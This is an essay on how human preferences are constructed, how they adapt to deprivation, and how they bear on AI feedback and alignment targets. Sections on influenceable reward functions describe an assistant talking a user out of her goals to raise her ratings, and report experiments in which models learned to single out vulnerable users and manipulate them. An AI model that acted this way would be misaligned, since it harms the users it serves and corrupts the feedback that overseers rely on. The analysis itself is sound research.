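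Slovic concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often don't have a ranking of their options until they need one. They then construct it from whatever the question brings to mind, so different questions can produce different rankings. He did not mean that every preference is constructed this way. Most people already know whether they like coffee, for example. Construction is most likely when the options are unfamiliar or force a trade-off between things people don't normally compare, like lives and dollars.

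Plott replied in 1996 with the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have stable preferences but need practice and real incentives to find out what they are. In his account, a novice's first answers are impulsive, and they become more consistent as she sees what follows from them. If he is right, a preference reversal in the laboratory reflects inexperience and is weak evidence of how the same person would choose after practice.

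There is good evidence that practice affects how often people reverse their preferences. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran the trader's money pump on participants and found that reversals became much less common after a few rounds. James Cox and Grether reported in 1996 that when people priced bets in repeated auctions, the usual pattern of reversals had largely disappeared by the fifth auction. But in 2009 Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer ran such markets for longer and found that people began to reverse in the opposite direction, underpricing the long shot after losing money on it. This new inconsistency suggests that practice does more than reveal preferences that were there from the start.

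Consistent answers also don't prove that a preference existed beforehand. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would pay a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number for various products, and then asked for the most they would pay. The fifth of the students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, so their offers were in a sensible order. Later studies have generally found smaller effects. Still, someone can start from an arbitrary number and keep her later answers consistent with it, and to an observer this would look the same as discovering what she wanted.

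Slovic and Plott are probably each right about different decisions. Practice helps when people quickly find out how their choice turned out, as they do with lunch or a small bet. Few people choose a career often enough to get good at it, and nobody repeats the choice under the same conditions. Raters of chatbot answers get a lot of practice, but they seldom find out whether the answer they preferred served anyone well. They mostly learn how the company wants them to rate. This should make their ratings more consistent, but Plott's explanation for consistency was that practice helps people discover their own preferences.

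### How the question affects feedback on AI

AI developers choose how to ask for feedback, and researchers have begun to measure how much the choice matters.

In 2024 Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover compared two common formats for feedback on AI answers. Annotators either scored each answer or said which of two was better. The preferences implied by the scores differed from the comparisons about 60% of the time. Some of this may be harmless, because two answers can both deserve a 5 even if one is slightly better. But human annotators also seemed to look for different things in each format, giving higher scores to dense answers but favouring accurate ones when they compared. The evaluation format also affected which model looked best. A system that used comparison data beat one that used scores when evaluators compared answers, but not when they scored them.

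The wording of the question also matters. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) ran three studies in which people compared short clips of behaviour in a simple game. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip that collects more reward, but people may instead be judging how good the decisions were. For example, one driver might pick up a coin while heading the wrong way, while another collects nothing but is taking the best route to a valuable delivery. People judging by reward so far would choose the first clip, while people judging the decisions would choose the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that they could move people's answers towards either way of judging by changing the question, training people, or showing them the relevant quantities. They wanted cleaner data, with people answering the question that the algorithm assumes they are answering. The participants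 had not changed their minds about what was good in the game, but a developer who did not know which question they had in mind would have learned the wrong reward.

Raters also need to know whom an answer is for. Chaitanya Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied vague requests, such as one to explain how antibiotics work, where the best answer depends on how much the user already knows. They gave evaluators details about the user's needs before asking them to compare answers. This sometimes reversed which of two models ranked higher, and evaluators relied less on superficial features such as style. Like the polite guest, a rater is not being inconsistent if they prefer a short, simple explanation for a child but not for a medical student.

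The format also affects AI judges' choices, which matters more as developers use them in place of people. Tuhina Tripathi and colleagues (2025) rewrote weaker answers to include features that AI judges tend to favor, such as a more assertive tone. This flipped about 35% of the judges' comparisons, but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. These reversals are hard to justify, since an assertive tone does not make a wrong answer better. But the results don't show that developers should always use scores, because Tripathi and colleagues tested AI judges, and the people in Bansal's study paid more attention to accuracy when they compared answers directly.

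People's standards can also change while they are rating. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues observed nine professionals checking language model output, and found that they needed criteria to grade the output but worked out many of them by grading it. Slovic would say they were constructing their preferences, while Plott would say they were discovering them. Either way, their first and last grades followed different standards, and a reward model fitted to all the grades would treat the difference as random error.

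Adding a third option can also shift choices in ways that the Bradley–Terry rule and Luce's more general version do not allow. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Tversky offered people either $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When other people were also offered a plainer pen, only 2% took it, but 46% took the elegant one. Under Luce's rule, the plainer pen should have drawn people from the other two options in proportion to their shares, leaving the elegant pen with about 35%. People have little reason to want a pen more because a worse one is beside it. But Shane Frederick and colleagues found in 2014 that such effects occur mainly when people compare options described by numbers, and rarely when they see or taste the real thing. Raters read whole answers, so this may not be a large problem for RLHF, and knowing whom the answer is for probably matters more.

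### Which differences should a system respect?

Economists often treat any departure from their models as evidence that people are irrational. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* examines this inference in light of Sen's work. The example of the guest shows that the inference is too hasty. But not every reversal expresses a hidden value, as the example of the students' social security numbers shows.

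An effect can be systematic without reflecting what people value. The guest leaves the last apple every time, but people also overprice long shots quite reliably. Randomly varying the order and wording of questions and averaging the results doesn't tell us which effects reflect values. Averaging is a good way to remove a preference for whichever answer comes first, but applied to the guest's choices, it leads to the robot's mistaken belief that she doesn't care whether she has an apple.

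A better test is to show the person both of her choices and ask whether she stands by them. The guest would, and she could explain how the two baskets differed. A student who learns that the last digits of her social security number affected her offer would probably want to change it. When Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed some of the people who had reversed, most eventually changed an answer, but some refused even after hearing how a trader could take their money. If someone understands all that and still sees nothing wrong, we can say only that she has given no reason for her answers, not that they were a slip.

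The test takes time, so developers could use it on a sample of raters. They would learn which features of the context to record, such as who is asking and why, and which to balance out, such as the order of the answers. The test also has the weakness that Infante and colleagues found in appeals to Joe's true self, because what a person stands by may depend on her mood and on how we ask. For the road-safety programmes, many people might stand by both answers and feel torn.

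The assistant could use the same test with the care worker by showing her both descriptions of the senior post at once and asking what she thinks. She may say that she hadn't thought about the team, or that her residents matter more than any title. If she says she doesn't know, the assistant should not treat whichever answer she gave more often before as her preference.

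## What if people want less because they have had less?

Suppose the care worker compares the two descriptions of the senior post, still turns it down, and explains why. She might have come to that view only because her employer kept refusing to promote her. Her preference would then be adaptive. Asking whether she stands by it wouldn't reveal this, because people who have given up on something can be consistent about not wanting it.

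### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and says they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If someone fences off the vine, the fox loses nothing by that standard, since he doesn't want the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so it is hard to justify the fence by appealing to his preferences.

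Elster thought the fox adapts in this way without knowing it. He contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately learn to want what they can have. A runner with a ruined knee might take up swimming and work at enjoying it. Elster noticed that people who adapt without realising it tend to devalue what they can't have, often more than they need to, while planners tend to value what they can have more highly.

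These tendencies don't explain why one process is worse than the other, since in both a person's wants change because an option is missing. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) looks for the difference. The difference can't just be that the fox's change is unconscious, because hunger and tiredness also give us preferences without our planning them. Nor can it be that the planner's changes follow her wishes about what to want. Marilyn Friedman describes a woman who was brought up to obey her husband. The woman hates washing the dishes and wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. If that wish leads her to stop minding the dishes, she hardly seems more in charge of her life.

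Colburn argues that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. The fox could hardly go on calling the grapes sour if he realised that he did so only because they were too high. The runner's preference is not adaptive in this sense, because she can know that she swims because of her knee and still want to swim.

This suggests asking the care worker whether the refusals changed her mind. She may say that of course they did, and that she is glad to have stopped chasing promotions. Or the question may upset her, and she may find that she still wants the job. But she may also sincerely deny that the refusals influenced her, and then an observer would need other evidence, such as what she said before the first refusal.

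### Sen on small mercies

Elster objected to how the fox came by his preference. Sen was more concerned with what we miss when we judge people's well-being by their satisfaction. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) he wrote about beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they have to keep going. Judged by whether their desires are satisfied, they seem much less deprived than they are. This argument applies whether or not they ever wanted more. A woman who has never imagined owning land still lacks it, even though she never had to talk herself out of wanting it.

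This was one of the arguments that led Sen to capabilities. In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", he imagined a disabled man who is no less happy than other people, perhaps because he is cheerful by nature or because he expects little. A utilitarian would see no reason to give him anything extra, and neither would someone who wanted everyone to have equal incomes, although he needs more money than others to get about. Sen proposed looking at what the man can do, such as moving around, feeding himself and taking part in the life of his community.

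Sen later used "functionings" to mean the things a person does and is, and "capability" to mean the range of functionings open to her. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving are equally hungry, but the one fasting could eat. A capability measure records that difference, and it doesn't change if the starving person becomes resigned to hunger.

Someone still has to decide which capabilities matter. Sen left much of that decision to public discussion. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten, including bodily health, bodily integrity and control over one's environment, and argued that every government should bring its citizens up to a minimum level of each. She gave informed desires only a supporting role in justifying the list. In her view, governments should provide the capabilities and leave people free not to use them, so a person who has enough food may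 still choose to fast.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they became much less satisfied and began to demand water, electricity and visits from a health worker. The programme would have counted as a failure if the government had judged it by how content the women were.

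### Widows, widowers and reported illness

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health conducted in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. He reported in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) that 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. For "indifferent" health alone, the figures were 45.6% and zero. Sen thought it very unlikely that the widows were really healthier, because women in the region generally got less food and medical care.

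Subtracting one set of figures from the other shows that 2.9% of widowers and 2.5% of widows said they were plainly ill. Nearly all of the gap is therefore in the vaguer category, where a person's expectations most influence her answer. We would expect this if Sen is right.

But the widows and widowers may have differed in other ways. Young widowers often remarried, while custom kept most Hindu widows from doing so, which would make the widowers in the survey older on average than the widows. A widow who depended on her husband's family might also have been reluctant to complain to an official in front of them. If she felt ill and badly wanted treatment but didn't say so, her answer would reflect her position in the household rather than adaptation.

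Sen's other evidence compares whole populations. In a 2002 article in the *British Medical Journal*, he pointed out that people in Kerala live longer than people in any other large Indian state but report by far the most illness, even among people of the same age. People in Bihar, where lives are shorter and medical care is poor, report very little illness. People in the United States report even higher rates of the same diseases than people in Kerala. Judged only by these reports, Bihar would seem the healthiest of the three.

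Sen's explanation is that people with more schooling and better access to doctors are more likely to recognise an illness. Better medicine may also keep more people alive with long-term conditions, so some of the extra illness reported in Kerala could be real. The pattern between states also doesn't hold for individuals. In 2009, S. V. Subramanian and colleagues found that less educated people in India were more likely to say their health was poor. We would expect the reverse if deprivation usually stopped people from noticing or mentioning illness.

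All these figures come from what people say about their health, which expresses a belief rather than a preference. Someone in Bihar who doesn't know she has anaemia may want to be healthy as much as anyone in Kerala does. The surveys show that people's reports can be a poor guide to how they are doing, but the surveys are weak evidence that deprivation has changed what people want.

### Would full information help?

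If the fox really believes that the grapes are sour, we can correct him by giving him one to taste. Similarly, the women in Andhra Pradesh wanted clean water once they understood what dirty water was doing to them. An account of welfare based on informed preferences handles both cases well.

But the fox may know exactly how sweet the grapes are and have lost his taste for sweet things. Another of Nussbaum's examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The men she worked with could move on to better-paid jobs that were closed to women. She knew this and saw no point in getting upset about something she couldn't change, so no fact about wages would have made her discontented. She may only have been discouraged, still wanting a better job but not wasting energy on it. If she had stopped wanting one, she would have had an adaptive preference despite being well informed.

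A defender of informed preferences could count more things as information. The care worker could learn why her preference changed, as Colburn's account suggests, and could try the senior post for a month to find out what it is like. This would probably help a good deal. But the month might also give her new tastes, so if she enjoyed it, we couldn't be sure whether she had recovered an old preference or formed a new one. Or she might try the post, understand everything about her past and still prefer her present job. An idealiser would then have to accept that preference or appeal to a standard other than her informed preferences, as Arneson eventually did.

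### Does it matter where a preference came from?

Accepting her answer may be reasonable, because adapting is sometimes the best thing a person can do. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke imagines a teenager, Ann, who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons could improve. Her parents can't grant the wish, so they might do well to interest her in painting or sport instead. Zinke thinks changing Ann's wish in this way can be right even if it is an informed preference.

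The philosopher Donald Bruckner goes further and argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. Most of us like the food we grew up with and aim for careers that we have some chance of entering. If adapting to the available options discredited a preference, we would have to dismiss most of our preferences. Bruckner would instead ask whether the person endorses the preference when she reflects on it. This gives the care worker a say, but someone who has learned from injustice to expect little may firmly endorse her preferences. Requiring her to reflect with full information would raise Sobel's and Rosati's objections again.

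In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey argued that adaptation doesn't explain what is wrong with the preferences that worry us. If a person has no false beliefs, has thought about her preference properly, and really values what she prefers, Dorsey sees no reason to discount the preference just because it is adaptive. If one of these conditions isn't met, that already explains why we should discount it.

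I find no case above that clearly refutes him.

Jayamma comes closest, but the wrong in her case seems to be the kiln's rule keeping women out of the better jobs, and we can object to that rule whatever she prefers. Still, an observer seldom knows whether a person has reflected properly, and a history of being refused things is a good reason to ask.

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) treats the label "adaptive preference" roughly as a reason to start a conversation. Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in bad conditions, and would probably change if she examined it or her conditions improved. She warns that outsiders often mistake a bargain for a preference. A woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may want to eat more but have decided that keeping his goodwill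 matters more to her than the extra food. If she already thinks she deserves better, telling her so would not help, but an income of her own might.

Outsiders can also be wrong about what is bad for someone. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that 54.3% of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed described their quality of life as good or excellent. Someone who assumes that disability makes life much worse may attribute these answers to adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this reasoning is circular. Most of us are content to lack abilities we have never had, and people call that contentment adaptive only if they already think the lack is a misfortune. If we dismiss disabled people's testimony on these grounds, nothing they say could count as evidence that their lives go well.

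Sen's example of the disabled man with a jolly disposition can be misused in the same way. We can avoid this by separating what he needs from how good his life is. He may be right that his life is going well and still be unable to get into the town hall. A ramp would let him in without anyone correcting his preferences.

### An assistant that teaches people to want less

Zinke points out that we can satisfy a preference by changing the world or by changing the preference. She imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes them want whatever is already the case. Wishing that nobody would interfere with their wishes wouldn't protect them, because the machine can change that wish first. Most people would refuse to be plugged in, but a theory that counts only satisfied preferences can't easily explain why they should refuse.

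Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that an AI system rewarded for satisfying people can have a similar incentive. They extend the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the system does. The system must then be scored by one of those reward functions or some combination of them, and the choice matters a great deal.

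Suppose the care worker had used the assistant years ago, when she still wanted a senior post. She rates her satisfaction out of 10 each month, and the developer trains the assistant to maximise her total score over two months. The assistant can help her apply again, or it can spend the first month persuading her that the job isn't for her.

If the assistant helps her apply, she gives the first month a 3. She has a 20% chance of getting the post. If she gets it, she will give the second month a 9, and if not, a 2. Her expected rating for the second month is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, for an expected total of 6.4. If the assistant talks her out of applying, she is annoyed and gives the first month a 2. But by the second month she is content with her present job and gives it a 7, for a total of 9. So the assistant gets a higher total rating by changing her preference.

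| What the assistant does | Her rating each month, at the time | Both months by her original preferences | Both months by the preferences she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps her apply | 3 + 3.4 = 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Talks her out of it | 2 + 7 = 9 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 7 + 7 = 14 |

The last column assumes that once she is content, she is also glad of the month in which the assistant persuaded her.

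Her chances of promotion matter too. If she has probability p of getting the post, helping her apply gives an expected total of 3 + 9p + 2(1 − p), or 5 + 7p. This is more than 9 only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. The assistant therefore gains more by teaching her not to mind when her employer is less likely to promote her.

An assistant that planned only one month ahead would help her apply, because 3 is more than 2. Carroll and colleagues explain that a short horizon can remove some incentives of this kind, since influence often takes time to produce a benefit. But it can create others. A recommender system that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead may take into account the loss of the user's trust. And if the developer asked the care worker for her rating only at the end of the first month, after the assistant had changed her mind,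 persuading her would score higher than helping her apply, even over that single month.

Carroll and colleagues compare training recommender systems on engagement to using the first column of ratings, because users click according to the tastes they have at the time. They compare standard RLHF to using the last column, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. These comparisons depend on simplifications, and a system may have the incentive without having learned to act on it.

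### Which changes should a system be allowed to make?

We can't conclude from the numbers that the assistant is doing anything wrong. If we replace the care worker with Ann and the senior post with a recording contract, the same table could describe a tactful friend. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an example in which an AI system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The influence can seem welcome if the story is changed and the mathematics stays the same.

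They compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. Using a person's original preferences would stop the assistant from talking the care worker out of applying, but it would also hold her to preferences she might later abandon for good reasons. It can even lead a system to change the person. If a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, a system that serves this ambition may push him into a life that makes him hate poetry.

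Another option is to use the preferences the care worker would have developed without the assistant. But years of refusals would have shaped those preferences anyway, so the assistant would be acting on the same adapted preferences it was supposed to avoid causing.

The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. The ambitious care worker wants help with her application, but the contented one might think it a waste of an evening, and then the assistant could not help. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many settings doing nothing may be the only option that meets this standard.

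Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this is too conservative, because influence is unavoidable and some of it is good. They would let a system pursue a person's well-being within five constraints:

- It should not create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her longer-term goals and values.
- She should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- It should not change her preferences too much or too quickly, compared with some baseline.
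- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

These would rule out some ways of talking the care worker out of applying, such as telling her that the senior post pays no more than her own. The second constraint is weaker than it looks, because Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the preferences she has at the end. If the assistant succeeds in making her content, she will endorse what it did. The limit on how far her preferences may change could still rule this out, depending on the baseline used to measure the change. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing her with how she would have been without the system is not enough when her circumstances were already harming her. They leave the baseline and the limits for others to set, and they have not tested the proposal on people.

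### Evidence from experiments

In simulations, training language models on approval can produce manipulation. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom would reward harmful or manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behave normally with everyone else. The simulated users' preferences didn't change over time, so the experiment shows only that models can learn to exploit users' weaknesses for approval, which is part of what Carroll and colleagues predicted.

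Other experiments test whether using AI changes what real people want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

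Judging by the sizes of the groups, about 68% of the people assigned to the chatbot had wanted an AI to begin with, as had about 62% of those assigned to a person. Most of the difference therefore came from people becoming more willing to talk to a human after they had done so, rather than from a large shift towards AI. Many had expected a stranger to judge them more harshly than the stranger did. This looks like an ordinary case of people changing their minds after learning something.

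Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is closer to the worry about adaptation, because people often turn to AI for support when they have nobody else to talk to, and they might then come to prefer it to human company. The study doesn't show whether this happened to any of the participants, or whether they simply found the chatbot more helpful than they had expected.

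In *Tailored to you* (2026), users also felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions and told it more about themselves, whether or not it was personalised. The researchers don't claim that the closeness caused the disclosure, or the reverse. None of these experiments involved a system that its developers had rewarded for changing participants' preferences. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that there is still little direct evidence of companies using deployed AI systems to shape preferences for profit, although several experiments have found that conversations with AI can change people's opinions.

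## Which preferences, if any, should an AI system follow?

All eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared score an AI system by some version of a person's preferences. In 2020, Gabriel had asked the more basic question of whether a system should follow preferences at all. He compared six things it could follow, mostly for the simple case of one person and one machine.

### From instructions to values

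The simplest option is for the system to follow instructions. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly that. A very literal system could likewise give its user what she asked for but didn't want, so Gabriel next considers expressed intentions, or what the user meant by her instructions. To work these out, a system needs a good grasp of language, customs and institutions, and Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on this. But a system that acts faster than people can direct it will face situations nobody has formed an intention about. People can also intend harm, or intend something only because they have their facts wrong.

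Revealed preferences could guide the system when nobody is directing it, and people's behaviour supplies plenty of data. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as Ng and Russell found. People's everyday choices are also weak evidence of what they would want in a rare situation such as an emergency, when a mistake may matter most.

Gabriel's deeper objection is that it isn't clear why someone's past choices should have any authority over what a machine ought to do. People sometimes choose what harms them. They may also want to control other people's private lives or see other people fail. And people who have had few opportunities may ask for less because they wrongly believe they are entitled to no more, so a system that acted on their choices would be acting on the results of discrimination.

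Informed preferences avoid many of these errors, but developers can't observe such preferences. They would have to correct the preferences people actually show, so the method would no longer rest on observation alone. Gabriel also appeals to David Hume, who held that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not to decide what to want. On this view, someone who knows everything and reasons perfectly might still want to hurt himself or others.

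Kant, Parfit and Sen held that reason can judge our aims as well as how we pursue them, so it could rule out a life spent counting blades of grass. But some philosophers deny that reason can judge aims, and those who think it can disagree about which aims it allows. Gabriel therefore looks for a less disputed target for alignment.

People disagree less about interests, meaning what is good for a person regardless of what she wants. Most accept that health, safety, education and friendship are in a person's interest. A system that promoted its user's interests wouldn't help her harm herself, and one that considered everybody's interests would be less likely to harm other people. But stealing may be in someone's interest, and punishing an innocent man may be in a whole society's interest if it prevents a riot. We would also have to decide whether the interests of animals and future people count.

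The last target is values, which for Gabriel means that the system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. In practice, the system would follow people's beliefs about what is good. Gabriel thinks this could make sense even if there are no objective moral facts, because shared moral beliefs help people cooperate. Moral principles can also combine the other targets. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle leaves people free to do as they like unless they would harm someone else, and a system could follow its user's instructions within that limit.

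### What each target means for the care worker

The care worker told her assistant that she didn't want help and would rather stay in her present job. Suppose she would apply for the senior post if she knew what it paid.

| Target | What the assistant goes by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her words, taken literally | Stops helping with everything, including her rota |
| Expressed intentions | What she meant | Drops the application and carries on with the rota |
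| Revealed preferences | Her record of applying for senior posts | Drafts an application |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she knew the salary | Drafts an application |
| Interests | Her income, health, relationships and self-respect | Recommends whichever job is better for her overall |
| Values | A principle, such as correcting people's mistakes and letting them decide | Tells her the salary, then does as she asks |

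Revealed and informed preferences just happen to agree here. If she has since promised the residents' families that she will stay, she might turn the post down even after learning the salary. Her informed preference would then be to stay, but her revealed preference, inferred from her old applications, would still favour applying. An assistant that followed her interests might recommend the post anyway, because keeping the promise costs her money.

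The last row depends entirely on the principle. If the assistant had to give priority to whoever is worst off, it might favour the residents, or a colleague who needs the higher salary more than she does. A developer who decides to align a system with values therefore still has to choose the principle that determines what it will do.

### Choosing principles fairly

Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could each accept for their own reasons, instead of trying to find the true moral theory and program it into AI. He doubts that any theory we now have is the whole truth. Even if one were, reasonable people would still disagree about how to live, as Rawls pointed out, and evidence and argument would not persuade them all. Developers who built the theory into a powerful technology would therefore be imposing it on everyone else. Gabriel considers three ways to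 find principles that people could share.

People may already agree on some principles. Many support human rights, for example, some because they think life is sacred and others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state. But the most widely supported rights mostly forbid things such as violence, so they give an AI system little guidance about what to do beyond avoiding those things. Rights to food or health care would give it more guidance, but fewer people accept them. Agreement can also be shallow. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 AI ethics documents and found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa and South America had contributed very little.

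A different approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society or moral beliefs. Gabriel expected them to choose safety, probably some human control, and perhaps special concern for those who gain least from AI. Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested part of this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). Across five studies with 2,508 participants, people were more likely to want an AI assistant to help the worst-off member of a group first if they did not know their own position in the group.

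The remaining approach is to combine people's views, by adding up their preferences or voting. Kenneth Arrow and others proved that no method for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of a short list of mild conditions. Gabriel sees more hope in public discussion followed by a vote on a system's most basic rules, because people would then have actually endorsed those rules.

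These methods still rely partly on preferences. Weidinger's participants stated a preference between principles, under conditions meant to make the choice fair. The veil of ignorance withholds information from the person choosing, whereas accounts of informed preferences add it. Both require someone to decide which conditions make a person's answer worth following.

### Was Gabriel too quick?

In *The alignment problem's problem*, Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) argue that Gabriel dismisses idealised preferences too quickly. They defend a version of ideal observer theory, which in its usual form holds that an act is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. They also describe an empirical method for approximating what such observers would prefer.

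The two had proposed a similar method in 2021 for deciding which patients should receive donated kidneys. People say which features of a patient ought to count, then choose between two patients at a time, and a computer model learns how much weight they give to each feature. The aim is to correct the resulting judgements for ignorance, confusion and bias. For example, if participants said that race should not matter but their choices favoured patients of one race, the researchers could remove the influence of race from the model, using a standard the participants themselves had accepted.

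This is a good answer to Gabriel's complaint about filters. It also helps that revealed preferences need a filter too, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without assuming something about how people make mistakes. If needing a corrective filter is an objection to informed preferences, it applies to revealed preferences as well.

The method does less to answer Hume, because it removes biases that people disown, and someone who openly wants his rivals to suffer doesn't disown that desire. An impartial observer wouldn't share his malice, but only because we have required impartiality, which is a moral condition on top of full information. She may also have different preferences from the person the system is meant to serve. For example, she might think the senior post should go to a better-qualified colleague, when the care worker only wanted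 help with a letter.

Gabriel accepts that informed preferences would avoid many errors, and concludes only that a system following them may still need further limits on what it does. Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong could accept those limits and still hold that informed preferences are the best guide within them.

### Yudkowsky's extrapolated humanity

The most ambitious target of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky (2004) starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his volition.

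Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out humanity's collective volition, which is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, had become the kind of people we would like to be, and had matured further together. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they don't.

Harsanyi and Railton also consider what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, but Yudkowsky adds their wish to be better people. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve, claiming that Steve is dangerous when his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he grew in that direction, he would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of his volition. This excludes some malicious aims by appealing to the person's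 own ideals, much as Sen's rankings of rankings would. It doesn't exclude the aims of someone who hates Steve and is happy to go on hating him.

Yudkowsky included growing up together to account for people's influence on one another, because he didn't want to extrapolate what each of us would become alone in a padded cell. The process could also revise itself based on which desires people want it to take into account and whether they would prefer an entirely different kind of AI. Yudkowsky saw it as a starting point from which humanity could choose something better.

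He used three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The care worker's informed preference about the salary is a short distance away, since she would probably understand it in a minute. A wish she could appreciate only after decades of moral growth would be much further away.

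Yudkowsky suggested that a distant wish should count for more when it forbids something than when it demands something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our much wiser descendants will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may justify stopping people from destroying all the cheesecakes, but it is a poor reason to make everyone eat more of them. This partly answers Rosati's worry that a fully informed adviser might have goals alien to our own, because the more alien the adviser, the less she could make us do. But Yudkowsky made these rules optional before he finished the essay, because he feared they would make mistakes in the original design too hard to correct.

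Yudkowsky also called the essay obsolete two days after writing it, said he might drop the idea within a year, and thought that some of the problems he was working on might be impossible to solve. He worried most that perhaps only 20% of people would turn out to be kind when extrapolated. The other 80% might then agree to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. This is Hume's objection applied to all of humanity, and Yudkowsky admitted that his proposal did not rule out this outcome.

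He refused to add a bill of rights, partly because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. Instead, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the project. He also denied that the result would have moral authority and felt no obligation to change his opinions to match it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article, restricts the proposal to extremely advanced systems whose developers are extremely confident that they can align them with complicated targets.

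Gabriel notes that the proposal would still need a rule for combining people's wishes. Yudkowsky knew this and allowed that a strong, settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. But whoever writes the first version of that rule has some influence over everything that follows.

### Answering to the people a system affects

Yudkowsky thought it would hurt humanity if the AI argued with people or even showed its reasoning, because they might stop thinking for themselves. By contrast, Gabriel's later paper with Keeling, *A Matter of Principle* (2025), argues that the people an AI system affects are owed a justification for how it behaves.

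They criticise two popular targets for alignment, human intentions and the formula that AI should be "helpful, honest and harmless". They think neither gives enough guidance to systems that work in many settings and deal with several people at once, and neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's conduct to people with different values. They propose aligning AI with principles that result from fair processes, and expect those principles to vary with the context. They have described the resulting set of principles as complete, although for a talk at Oxford in January 2025 Gabriel described it only as fuller, which is more plausible.

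Gabriel already favoured fair principles in 2020, but he reached them by starting with one person and one machine and finding that instructions, preferences and interests were not enough. His later work with Keeling centres on the claims of everyone affected. If the care worker's AI assistant exaggerated her experience in an application, it might satisfy her intentions and her informed preferences. A colleague competing for the same post would still have a complaint, and on the newer account that complaint is a sign of misalignment.

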